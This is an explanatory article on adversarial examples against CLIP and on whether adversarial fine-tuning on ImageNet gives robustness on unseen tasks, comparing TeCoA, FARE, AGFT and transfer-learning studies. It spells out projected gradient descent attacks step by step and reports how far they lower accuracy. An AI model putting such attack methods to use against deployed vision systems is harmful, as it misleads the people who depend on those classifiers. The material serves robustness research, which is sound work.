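# Adversarial training for zero-shot robustness: whether robustness learned on one task transfers to new tasks in vision-language models

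## Adversarial examples, CLIP and what zero-shot robustness means

Zero-shot adversarial robustness is the ability of an image model to correctly classify deliberately altered images in tasks that were not used to make it robust. Tiny changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from such altered images. Standard adversarial training protects a model on one task with a fixed list of classes, but people use foundation models such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, on tasks the models were never trained for. Since 2022, researchers have asked whether the protection can carry over to new tasks, and what makes it do so.

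### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. For images, a perturbation budget, written ε, usually limits how far any single pixel value may move. A digital image normally stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. Models work with these numbers divided by 255, so budgets are written as fractions. A budget of 2/255 lets each value move up or down by two levels, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 118 to 122. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, describe changes at 2/255 as completely imperceptible and think that a user paying close attention could notice them at 4/255.

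The budget limits how much each pixel value can change but not how many values can change, so an attacker can change them all. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for CLIP, has 150,528 values. Suppose a model scores a class by a weighted sum of these values, with every weight 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative. Changing one value by 2/255 shifts the score by less than 0.0001. Changing every value by 2/255, with each change chosen to push the score in the same direction, shifts it by almost 12. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically shifts the score by about 0.03. Over changes this small, deep networks often behave enough like weighted sums for the same attack to work.

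### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, 𝒟 the distribution of the task's data, θ the model's weights and δ the change to the image. The loss *L* grows as the model's answer gets worse. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the change within the budget that most increases the loss for this model on this image. The defender then chooses weights, in the outer minimization, to keep the loss low even under that worst change. If the inner maximum were small for every image, no attack method could succeed within the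 budget.

Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a deep network, so in practice an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which gives, for each value, the direction that makes the model's answer worse.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in that direction, using only the sign of the gradient.
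4. Project the result back into the budget: reset any value that has moved more than ε from the original to the limit, and keep all values within the valid range for an image.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel value change by at most 8 levels and used seven steps of 2 levels each. A pixel value of 120 might start at 123, then rise to 125 and 127. The next step would take it to 129, so the projection would bring it back to 128. During training, PGD alters every image in a batch this way using the model's current weights, and an ordinary training update then lowers the loss on the altered images. The attack starts afresh on the next batch because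 the weights have changed.

This works only if PGD comes close to the true worst case. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images but with very similar losses, and they conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not find much worse ones. Their best CIFAR-10 model classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. With the same attack budget, it scored 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. Measured robustness is therefore only an upper bound, since a better attack could lower it.

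*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that needs no hand-tuning. Two are forms of PGD that set their own step size, one of which uses a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the model's scores, and the other two are attacks of different kinds. AutoAttack was tested on more than 50 published models and gave lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but two cases. For 13 models, the drop exceeded 10%.

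### CLIP and zero-shot classification

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into an embedding, a vector in a space that both encoders share. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the pair on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. For a batch of *N* pairs they scaled every embedding to length one and computed the cosine similarity of each image with each text, which gives *N*² numbers. The contrastive loss pushes up the similarities of the *N* true pairs and pushes down the rest. With *u*ᵢ for the embedding of the *i*-th image and *v*ᵢ for that of its text, it is

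$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_j}} + \log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{s\,u_j\cdot v_i}}\right]$$

The first term is the loss for picking the correct text for an image from *N* candidates, and the second is the loss for picking the correct image for a text. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, so each image had one correct text and 32,767 wrong ones. The scale *s* is also learned during training, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 to keep training stable.

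The same comparison can be used to classify images for almost any task. A user puts each class name into a phrase such as "A photo of a {label}.", encodes the phrases, and assigns the image to the class whose text embedding, or class vector, has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because a new task requires only a new list of class names, with no training on that task. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard dataset of a thousand object classes, matching a well-known network trained on its 1.28 million labelled images.

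An invented example in two dimensions shows the arithmetic, though real CLIP embeddings have hundreds of dimensions. Suppose the embedding of a cat photograph is (0.6, 0.8), and an attack rotates it by about three degrees to (0.555, 0.832). The scale *s* is 100.

| Class | Text embedding | Similarity, original | Probability | Similarity, attacked | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.960 | 92% | 0.943 | 25% |
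| dog | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.936 | 8% | 0.954 | 75% |
| truck | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.280 | 0% | 0.333 | 0% |

The similarities for cat and dog each move by at most 0.02, but the answer changes because the class depends only on which similarity is highest. The scale then turns small gaps between similarities into large differences in probability. The attacker keeps the text fixed and searches for a pixel change that turns the image embedding far enough to change the class.

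### The vulnerability of unmodified CLIP

Such a change is easy to find for the real model. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, tested CLIP ViT-B/32, one of the smaller versions, on 16 classification datasets. Its average accuracy was 65.60% on the original images and 0.35% under attack at 2/255. Even on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten everyday classes where the model had been strongest, accuracy fell from 97.28% to 0.12%. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked the larger CLIP ViT-L/14, also at 2/255, and reduced its average accuracy on 13 datasets from 73.1% to 0.0%. Large vision-language models such as LLaVA have the same weakness because they take in images through CLIP's image encoder.

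CLIP's reputation for robustness rests on a different kind of test from the one behind these figures. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP holds up better than ordinary ImageNet models of equal accuracy on unaltered images from a new source. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) ran both kinds of test on CLIP ViT-B/32 and on a model of the same architecture trained on ImageNet labels. On ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes as drawings, sculptures and other renditions, CLIP scored 69.3% and the supervised model 44.7%. The supervised model did better against iterative attacks on ImageNet, where the median size of the smallest change that fooled it was about 0.004, or one level out of 255. For CLIP the median was about 0.001, a quarter of a level and less than an ordinary image file can record. The supervised model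 is fragile too, with about 2% accuracy at 8/255 against 0% for CLIP, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer it as a defence. The results do show that CLIP's broad pretraining, which helps it so much with unfamiliar pictures, gives it no protection against an attacker.

### The zero-shot robustness problem

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, posed the problem of making CLIP robust on tasks not known in advance. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, give it a formal statement. Let 𝔗 be a distribution over unseen classification tasks, where each task 𝒯 has its own classes and its own distribution of images 𝒟 with labels. The defender wants weights that solve

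$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}\sim\mathfrak{T}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathcal{T}}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The average over tasks is the only addition to the formula of Mądry and colleagues, but it changes what each side knows. The defender must fix the weights first, without knowing the task or seeing any of its data. The attacker moves second and knows the task and the correct labels. In the usual tests, the attacker also knows the weights, which PGD needs to compute gradients.

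A defender in that position cannot compute the average over tasks, let alone minimise it. Researchers instead use adversarial fine-tuning. They take the pretrained CLIP, choose one source dataset, usually ImageNet, and run adversarial training on it, normally updating the image encoder and leaving the text encoder unchanged. They start from a pretrained model partly to save compute. Radford and colleagues needed 12 days on 256 graphics processors to train their largest vision transformer, and each PGD step in adversarial training adds another pass through the network for every image. Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that their fine-tuning, two passes over ImageNet with ten-step PGD, took about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP.

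Fine-tuning solves the min-max problem only for the source dataset. An ordinary classifier learns from one-hot labels, which mark one class as correct and don't show how classes relate. It can score only the classes on its list, so someone has to retrain at least its last layer before it can take on a new task. CLIP can take on new tasks without retraining, and at least some of the robustness it gains on the source dataset transfers to them. Mao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with text embeddings as class vectors, a method called text-guided contrastive adversarial training (TeCoA), and improved average robustness by more than 31 points over unmodified CLIP on ImageNet and 15 other datasets. Researchers disagree about why the robustness transfers.

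*On the Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* argues that adversarial training on a chosen dataset "is not a true zero-shot scenario" and can make the model overfit to that dataset. The objection to the wording is fair if "zero-shot" has to mean no extra training at all, but most of this literature uses it to mean only that the test tasks were absent from the fine-tuning. Even that is a loose standard, since Radford and colleagues used the term for unseen datasets, while earlier work in computer vision had used it for unseen categories. ImageNet contains many kinds of dogs, trucks and birds, so a model fine-tuned on it has already been trained on most of the CIFAR-10 classes in some form. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which often count among the unseen datasets, consist entirely of ImageNet classes in other styles. Good results on them are evidence that robustness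 survives a change in the look of the images, but testing whether it extends to new concepts requires datasets less like ImageNet, such as textures, aircraft models or satellite photographs.

### How researchers report the results

Papers in this field mainly report clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. They measure zero-shot robustness as robust accuracy on tasks the model was not fine-tuned on. Cui and colleagues follow a common protocol. They fine-tune on ImageNet, test on ImageNet and 15 other datasets, and attack with two of the PGD variants from AutoAttack, at 20 iterations each.

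Figures from different papers are seldom comparable because the training recipes differ. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, note that the original TeCoA used only two PGD steps at a budget of 1/255, and that Schlarmann and colleagues later got better results from the same method with ten steps and a different optimiser. The source dataset also varies. Some methods were developed on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes, and Waseda and colleagues found that one method's set-up did worse when moved to the full ImageNet.

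A model that gives the same answer to every image is perfectly robust but useless, so robust accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of guessing. On PCAM, a set of tissue images that either contain a tumour or do not, one of the fine-tuned models of Schlarmann and colleagues scores 50.0% on clean images and 50.2% under attack at both 2/255 and 4/255. The attacks don't lower its accuracy, but guessing would do just as well, and the result still raises the model's average robust accuracy over 13 datasets.

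The other is whether the average includes the source dataset. Schlarmann and colleagues report ImageNet separately from the unseen datasets, while Cui and colleagues include it in their average of 16. In Cui and colleagues' results, two fine-tuning methods, FARE and TGA-ZSR, have almost the same average robust accuracy, 29.34% and 29.32%. But TGA-ZSR scores 38.72% on ImageNet and FARE only 23.80%. Without ImageNet, the averages are 28.7% for TGA-ZSR and 29.7% for FARE, so FARE did slightly better on the tasks it had never trained on, despite gaining far less on ImageNet.

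## Why adversarial training on one-hot labels protects only its own task

In *Trustworthy Foundation Models via Integrating Context*, a poster on their work with CLIP, Mao and Yang (2023) attributed the poor transfer of conventional adversarial training to its labels. They argued that such training aligns image embeddings with a one-hot label and can "only secure the task it has been adversarially trained on". They proposed aligning the embeddings with language instead. A sound geometric argument supports their claim, but "one-hot" covers two separate parts of a classifier, and using text changes only one of them.

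### The target and the class vectors

A classifier scores an image embedding against a vector for each class and turns the scores into probabilities. Training lowers a loss that compares these probabilities with a target. For a photograph of a Persian cat, a one-hot target assigns zero to both "Siamese cat" and "fire engine", so both are equally wrong.

In an ordinary classifier, the class vectors are rows of numbers in the last layer. They usually start out random, and training adjusts them with the rest of the network. The class names have no effect on this process, so if someone shuffled ImageNet's thousand class names beforehand and every goldfish photo was labeled "school bus", training would run exactly as before. Vectors for similar classes often end up close together because their images look alike, but they don't provide a way to work out a vector for a class missing from the training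 data, whereas CLIP's text encoder can produce one for any phrase.

TeCoA takes its class vectors from the text encoder but keeps the one-hot target. For one attacked image, the loss that Cui and colleagues give for it comes to

$$L = -\sum_{j} y_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{e^{s\,w_j\cdot u'}}{\sum_k e^{s\,w_k\cdot u'}}$$

Here *u*′ is the model's embedding of the attacked image, *w*ⱼ the vector for class *j* and *s* CLIP's scale. The target *y*ⱼ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds its method on TeCoA and describes the same loss as cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, with a one-hot label and fixed text embeddings.

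TeCoA differs from ordinary adversarial training in its class vectors, which come from language and stay fixed while the image encoder changes. In ordinary adversarial training, the class vectors are learned and change along with the encoder. The formulas don't support the claim in *Navigating the Trade-off* (Xu and Sun, 2025), a review of eight papers on the subject, that TeCoA replaces cross-entropy with a contrastive loss. When the candidate texts are class names, the half of CLIP's contrastive loss that matches each image to a text is the same calculation as cross-entropy.

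### The margin condition

The class vectors matter because they determine which movements of an embedding can change the answer. Let *u* be the original model's embedding of a clean image. After fine-tuning and an attack, the embedding is *u*′ = *u* + *d*, where *d* is the drift. It combines the effect of the attacker's pixel changes with the effect of the new weights. The image scores higher for class *i* than for class *j* if *w*ᵢ · *u*′ is greater than *w*ⱼ · *u*′, which is the same as

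$$(w_i - w_j)\cdot u \;+\; (w_i - w_j)\cdot d \;>\; 0$$

The first term is the clean margin, the lead that class *i* had in the original model. The second is how much drift changes that lead. The model still answers *i* only if the sum is positive for every rival class *j*. *TIMA* (2024), another adversarial fine-tuning method for CLIP, uses nearly the same quantity and calls it the "logit margin". It compares the correct class with the most confusing wrong one and reverses the sign.

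The invented cat photograph from the introduction to CLIP shows the condition at work. Its clean margin for "cat" over "dog" was 0.024, and the attack moved the embedding by (−0.045, 0.032). The vectors for cat and dog differ by (0.52, −0.36), so the drift changed the margin by

$$0.52 \times (-0.045) + (-0.36) \times 0.032 \approx -0.035$$

That is more than the 0.024 by which "cat" led "dog", so the model predicts "dog". The same drift reduces the lead of "cat" over "truck" only from 0.68 to about 0.61.

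The one-hot loss depends on these same differences and on nothing else about the embedding. Dividing the top and bottom of the probability for the correct class *i* by its own exponential turns the loss into

$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j\neq i} e^{-s\,(w_i - w_j)\cdot u'}\Big)$$

The loss stays the same if the embedding moves at right angles to every difference between class vectors. An attacker gains nothing from such a movement on the source task, so training does not prevent it. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so its class vectors have at most nine independent differences. The embeddings of CLIP ViT-B/32 have 512 dimensions, so training on CIFAR-10 would leave at least 503 in which an embedding could move without changing the loss.

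ImageNet makes the picture less clean. A thousand classes can have up to 999 independent differences, enough to reach every one of the 512 dimensions. The pressure on them is still uneven, as the gradient of the loss shows. A small training step pushes the embedding in the direction

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial u'} = s\sum_{j\neq i} p_j\,(w_i - w_j)$$

The training step weights each difference by the probability that the model gives to the wrong class. For the attacked cat, the model gives "dog" 75% and "truck" almost none, so the step improves the separation of cats from dogs but barely changes the separation of cats from trucks. Nearly all the weight goes to the classes that attackers can most easily confuse on the source task, and very little may go to the differences that matter for satellite photographs or aircraft models. Cui and colleagues find a similar concentration in a related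 loss, which trains the new model to reproduce the original model's probabilities. That loss weights each pair of classes by the product of their two probabilities, and most of the weight falls on a small share of the possible directions.

The one-hot target also sets no upper limit on the margin between the correct class and the others, so the loss keeps falling as that margin grows beyond its value in the original model. The loss does not penalize the embedding for moving away from its original position, as long as the move favours the correct class on the source task.

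### A worked example

Suppose the source task has two classes whose vectors differ by (1, 0), and adversarial training has reduced the harmful drift an attacker can cause along that direction to 0.1. Along (0, 1), which the source task doesn't use, the attacker can still cause a drift of 0.6 either way, and can reach both limits at once. The table applies the margin condition to the source task and two new tasks, each with a clean margin of 0.3.

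| Task | Difference between class vectors | Clean margin | Largest possible loss | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source task | (1, 0) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| New task, similar difference | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| New task, different difference | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.30 | 0.54 | −0.24 |

For the last task, the largest loss is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the attacker can change the answer. Of that loss, 0.48 comes from the direction that training ignored. More robustness on the source task would not help, because the attacker could still take away 0.48 even if training had removed the drift along (1, 0) entirely. The defender would have to cut the drift along (0, 1) from 0.6 to below 0.3, and nothing in the source task requires this. The attacker narrowly fails to change the answer on the middle task, because its classes differ in almost the same way as the ones in training.

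This example illustrates the mechanism but does not prove that real training behaves this way, because it assumes that drift stays large in directions that training did not target. In a deep network, the same layers produce every coordinate of the embedding, so a layer that has become less sensitive to small pixel changes may well reduce drift in all directions at once. Experiments are needed to measure how far this happens.

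Measurements by Cui and colleagues at least support the idea that the direction of drift matters more than its size. They compared fine-tuned versions of CLIP with the original on 500 images from each of 15 datasets that the models had not trained on. The fine-tuned versions included TeCoA and *AGFT* (2026). Like TeCoA, AGFT uses text embeddings as class vectors, but it replaces the one-hot target with probabilities from the original CLIP. Under attack, the average squared distance from the original clean embedding was 0.476 for TeCoA and 0.613 for AGFT, yet AGFT kept 45.0% of the original model's correct answers and TeCoA only 34.5%. More of AGFT's drift must therefore have been in directions that didn't matter for the task or that helped the correct class.

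The margin condition also fits an older result. On a personal research page, Mao summarizes a 2020 paper on multitask learning as finding that deep networks are vulnerable partly because they learn too few tasks. Each additional task depends on different distinctions between classes, so limiting drift in more directions helps reduce the training loss.

### Classes for which the model has no output

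The example so far assumes that the new task has class vectors. An ordinary ImageNet classifier has none for land-use classes in satellite photographs, such as vineyards, so both its clean and robust accuracy on those classes are undefined, and adversarial training cannot change this.

A classifier with a fixed list of classes can still be used on a new task when the new classes are groups of old ones. Researchers can combine its scores for all the dog breeds, for instance, to get a score for "dog". Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on two video datasets whose classes are broader versions of ImageNet classes. Instead of combining ImageNet scores, they built a CLIP classifier for each dataset directly from its class names. Across the datasets in their comparison, this improved CLIP's average robustness to images from new sources by 5%, though most of the gain came from a few datasets. The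 images were natural, not adversarial, but the result shows that a fixed list of classes is a disadvantage even when the new task is close to the old one.

Retraining the last layer can add entirely new classes, and it may still benefit from robust features in the layers below, but it is no longer zero-shot. The alternative is to replace the learned vectors with CLIP's original text embeddings, which works only if the image embeddings still match the text.

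### How fine-tuning breaks the match with text

Training with learned class vectors does nothing to preserve the match between image and text embeddings. Applying the same rotation to the image embeddings and the learned class vectors leaves the angles between them unchanged, so the scores, probabilities and loss also stay the same. The classifier remains exactly as accurate and robust on the source task, but the text embeddings have not rotated with the image embeddings.

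A quarter turn takes the cat photograph's clean embedding from (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.6). If the learned vectors make the same turn, the classifier still scores the photograph 0.960 for "cat". But its similarities to the original text embeddings become −0.28 for "cat", 0.35 for "dog" and 0.96 for "truck", so with those embeddings, a model that resists every attack on its own task would classify the unaltered photograph as a truck.

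In practice, fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and takes small steps, so it is unlikely to produce an exact quarter turn. The example shows only that the loss allows such changes. In the margin condition, these changes count as drift caused by the new weights, and they can reduce the margin on a new task to zero before any attack begins.

Xu and Sun report in their review that standard adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP on ImageNet improved robustness on ImageNet but almost completely destroyed the model's ability to generalise to 15 unseen datasets. They give no figures for this collapse. They attribute it to one-hot labels and cross-entropy, which separate the training of the image encoder from the text encoder. But they blame the wrong part of the loss, because TeCoA also uses one-hot labels and cross-entropy. The learned class vectors are the more likely cause.

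Using fixed text embeddings as class vectors prevents the image embeddings from rotating freely, because they have to stay close to the texts. But this keeps images matched to their texts only for the classes in the source dataset. Cui and colleagues found that TeCoA lowered CLIP's clean accuracy from 61.9% to 55.7% on ImageNet, the source dataset, and from an average of about 66% to about 49% on the 15 other datasets. Most of the drift in TeCoA's embeddings is present even without an attack. Their average squared distance from the original embeddings was 0.444 on clean images, which corresponds to an angle of about 39 degrees, and the attack raised it only to 0.476.

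Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller source dataset. When they fine-tuned CLIP on unaltered images, its accuracy rose on Tiny-ImageNet and fell on the other datasets. TeCoA made the model more robust on many datasets but greatly reduced its accuracy on clean images. They also found that adversarial fine-tuning moved the weights further from those of the original CLIP than ordinary fine-tuning did. Their explanation is that adversarial examples lie far from the images CLIP learned from, so the model has to change more to classify them correctly. Distance between weights is a rough measure, since a small change to some weights can alter the embeddings more than a large change to others. But the fall in accuracy on clean images is direct evidence that adversarial fine-tuning can damage the match between images and text, even when text supplies the class vectors.

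### The founding experiment

*Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, which introduced the problem of zero-shot adversarial robustness, compared training losses with and without text and combined them with two ways of adapting CLIP. Full fine-tuning updates the image encoder's weights, while visual prompt tuning freezes them and trains a small addition to the input.

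A visual prompt can be a set of extra vectors. CLIP's image encoder cuts an image into patches (49 for ViT-B/32) and turns each into a vector before processing them together. Prompt tuning adds a few more vectors to this sequence, the same ones for every image. Adversarial training adjusts these added vectors so that the frozen network classifies attacked images better. Ten such vectors would contain 7,680 trainable numbers, compared with about 88 million weights in the image encoder. In *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2024) consider frozen weights especially useful for models like CLIP because they help preserve the model's ability to generalise. They warn that fine-tuning the whole image encoder may destroy this ability.

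According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, Mao and colleagues trained TeCoA for ten passes over ImageNet. Visual prompt tuning gave more zero-shot robustness than full fine-tuning when the loss did not use text, but less when it did.

One would expect this reversal if fine-tuning without text breaks the match between images and text. Full fine-tuning can change millions of weights, so without text to constrain the image embeddings, it can move them much further than a prompt can from the text embeddings that new tasks rely on. When text embeddings serve as class vectors, this freedom does less damage, and full fine-tuning benefits from its greater capacity to learn robustness. If the only problem with text-free training were that it protects too few directions, full fine-tuning would have no obvious reason to do worse than prompt tuning. The result is not conclusive, because a prompt also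 has fewer parameters with which to overfit the source dataset, and that alone could give it an advantage when the loss poorly predicts performance on new tasks.

Freezing the weights does not fully prevent overfitting either. Yang and colleagues argue that prompts can also fit the adversarial examples of a small training set so closely that the model does worse on both clean and attacked images elsewhere. Their method ties the prompted model to a frozen copy of CLIP. On ImageNet, it beat the best earlier method by 16.91% in accuracy and 7.51% in robustness, averaged over training sets of different sizes.

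The size of the overall gain is less certain than the reversal. The 2022 paper reports an average gain of more than 31 points, while the 2023 poster by Mao and Yang reports 24% across 16 datasets, and neither explains the difference. Both figures compare the method with no defence, and a model could improve on that by a wide margin without text, so measuring what text contributes requires comparing training with and without it.

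### How much of the blame belongs to the labels

On that comparison, Mao states that the key is "to use the right language supervision". If "protects" means that the finished classifier resists attacks on a new task with no further training, then one-hot training protects only its own task in ordinary classifiers almost by definition, because they cannot take on a new task without further training. For CLIP, the claim concerns how much robustness survives when the model returns to classifying with text embeddings, which can be a matter of degree. In the worked example, some robustness can transfer to tasks whose classes differ in similar ways. The example also gives no reason to think that the image encoder has learned nothing useful for other tasks.

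TeCoA and the training it improved on both use one-hot labels, so TeCoA's success is not evidence against those labels. Testing them would require keeping the text embeddings and changing only the labels. AGFT comes close to this. On the 15 unseen datasets that Cui and colleagues tested, AGFT's average robust accuracy at 2/255 was about 34%, against 27% for TeCoA, and its clean accuracy was also about seven points higher. Some of the gap may come from training settings, because Cui and colleagues ran each method with its own. AGFT's target gives partial credit to related classes, which a one-hot label cannot do, but it also pulls the fine-tuned model back towards the original CLIP's predictions, and the gain could come from either effect.

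## The view that robust features are general and only the classifier must be retrained

Adversarial training on one-hot labels adjusts every layer of a network, but only the last layer depends on a list of classes. The earlier layers turn an image into features, a vector of numbers that the last layer uses to score each class. If training has made these features insensitive to small pixel changes, they may stay insensitive on images from another task. The robustness would then transfer, and the new task would need only a new classifier.

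If no perturbation within the budget changed an image's features, every classifier built on those features would be robust, whatever its classes. Real features always change a little, so whether the view holds depends on how much they change for images unlike those in training.

### A new last layer on frozen features

In *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) first tested where in the network the robustness lay. They took classifiers adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and divided each into 17 blocks. They then reset the last few blocks and retrained them on unaltered images. Robust accuracy rose slightly when they retrained only the final layers, but dropped suddenly once they retrained more blocks.

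Linear probing adapts a network to a new task by freezing its features and training a new linear layer on unaltered images. With features adversarially trained on CIFAR-100, the resulting CIFAR-10 classifier had 72.05% accuracy on clean images and 17.70% under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. With features from ordinary training, the figures were 83.05% and 0.00%. The new layer was trained without adversarial examples, so the 17.70% must come from the frozen features. It is still far below the 45.84% of a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10.

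The change of dataset accounts for some of that loss. To keep the type of image constant, Shafahi and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into two sets of 50 classes and adversarially trained a model on one set. A new layer for the same 50 classes reached 64.96% clean and 25.16% robust accuracy, and a new layer for the other 50 reached 58.48% and 15.86%. Robust accuracy was about 39% of clean accuracy for the first set and 27% for the second. With one-hot training, robustness was higher on the training classes, but much of it transferred to the other classes.

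Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, obtained much higher figures, but they also trained on adversarial examples of the new task. They adversarially trained a network on ImageNet images shrunk to CIFAR's 32 by 32 pixels, then adversarially trained the whole network for five more passes on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 57.4%, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training from scratch. On CIFAR-100 it was 33.5%, compared with 24.3%. These gains show that robust pretraining is a good starting point, but not that its robustness transfers without adversarial training on the new task.

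Hendrycks and colleagues' experiment with frozen features is better evidence for the view. They adversarially trained only the last layer and still got robust accuracy of 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100. This is slightly better than whole networks adversarially trained on the target datasets, even though the ImageNet features were not adjusted to the new images. They also removed 153 classes related to CIFAR-10 from ImageNet and lost only 1.04 points of robust accuracy. However, they ran that check on a smaller network and retrained all of it, so it does not show whether the last-layer result would hold without those classes.

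Adversarial training of the last layer probably explains little of the gap between 46.6% and the 17.70% of Shafahi and colleagues. *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) measured its effect on features learned by one-hot adversarial training on CIFAR-10. A linear layer trained on clean CIFAR-10 images gave 44.40% robust accuracy, and one trained on adversarial examples gave 46.75%. The effect could be larger on features from another dataset. But the two results also used different source data, and a source dataset with a thousand classes at the target's resolution may produce more useful features than CIFAR-100 does.

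Fan and colleagues mainly studied pretraining without labels. In contrastive learning on images alone, a network learns similar features for different versions of a picture, such as two crops, and different features for different pictures. Their method, AdvCL, adds an adversarial version of each picture and trains on artificial labels made by grouping similar images. They compared it with earlier label-free methods, including ACL, and with one-hot adversarial training. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, always with a new linear layer trained on clean images.

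| Training of the features | CIFAR-10, same dataset | CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100 to STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels | 42.22% | 22.26% | 19.53% | 19.54% |
| ACL | 39.13% | 25.29% | 16.33% | 21.75% |
| AdvCL | 42.57% | 25.74% | 19.78% | 20.86% |

One-hot training beat ACL by about three points on each source dataset but scored two to three points lower on STL-10, as we would expect if class labels make features more specific to the source task. The gap on STL-10 is small, though, and the one-hot features clearly retain some robustness there, since guessing would score 10% at best. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 share nine of their ten classes, so transfer between them mostly tests a change in image source. Transfer from CIFAR-100 to STL-10 is a somewhat harder test of whether robustness carries over to new classes.

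### Retraining the whole network

Training only a linear layer on frozen features usually lowers clean accuracy, because the features were not learned for the new task. Full fine-tuning recovers that accuracy but can erase the robustness. When Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned their CIFAR-100 network on unaltered CIFAR-10 images with almost no constraint, clean accuracy reached 89.07% and robust accuracy fell to 0.61%. They then added a penalty for moving the features of clean images away from those of the original robust network. At a suitable strength, the penalty gave 79.35% clean and 17.61% robust accuracy, which is about as robust as the frozen features, with clean accuracy seven points higher.

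Fan and colleagues left ordinary full fine-tuning out of their comparison because they considered it unable to preserve robustness. When they fine-tuned whole networks, they used only adversarial examples. For the one-hot network pretrained on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack on STL-10 from 22.26% to 33.10%, but it required further adversarial training on the new task.

The rule against ordinary fine-tuning has exceptions. In *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) compared ordinary fine-tuning with training only a new linear layer on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and Intel Image (photographs of six kinds of scene, such as forests and streets). They used two networks, one given one-hot adversarial training on CIFAR-100 and the other on ImageNet, and did all further training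 on clean images. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Source and new task | Budget | New linear layer | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 70.9% / 42.2% | 94.2% / 3.9% |
| CIFAR-100 to Fashion-MNIST | 8/255 | 84% / 56.2% | 95.1% / 40% |
| CIFAR-100 to Intel Image | 8/255 | 78.5% / 56.8% | 90.1% / 7.5% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 92.4% / 15.8% | 98.6% / 38.4% |
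| ImageNet to Fashion-MNIST | 1/255 | 87.2% / 0% | 95.7% / 63.5% |
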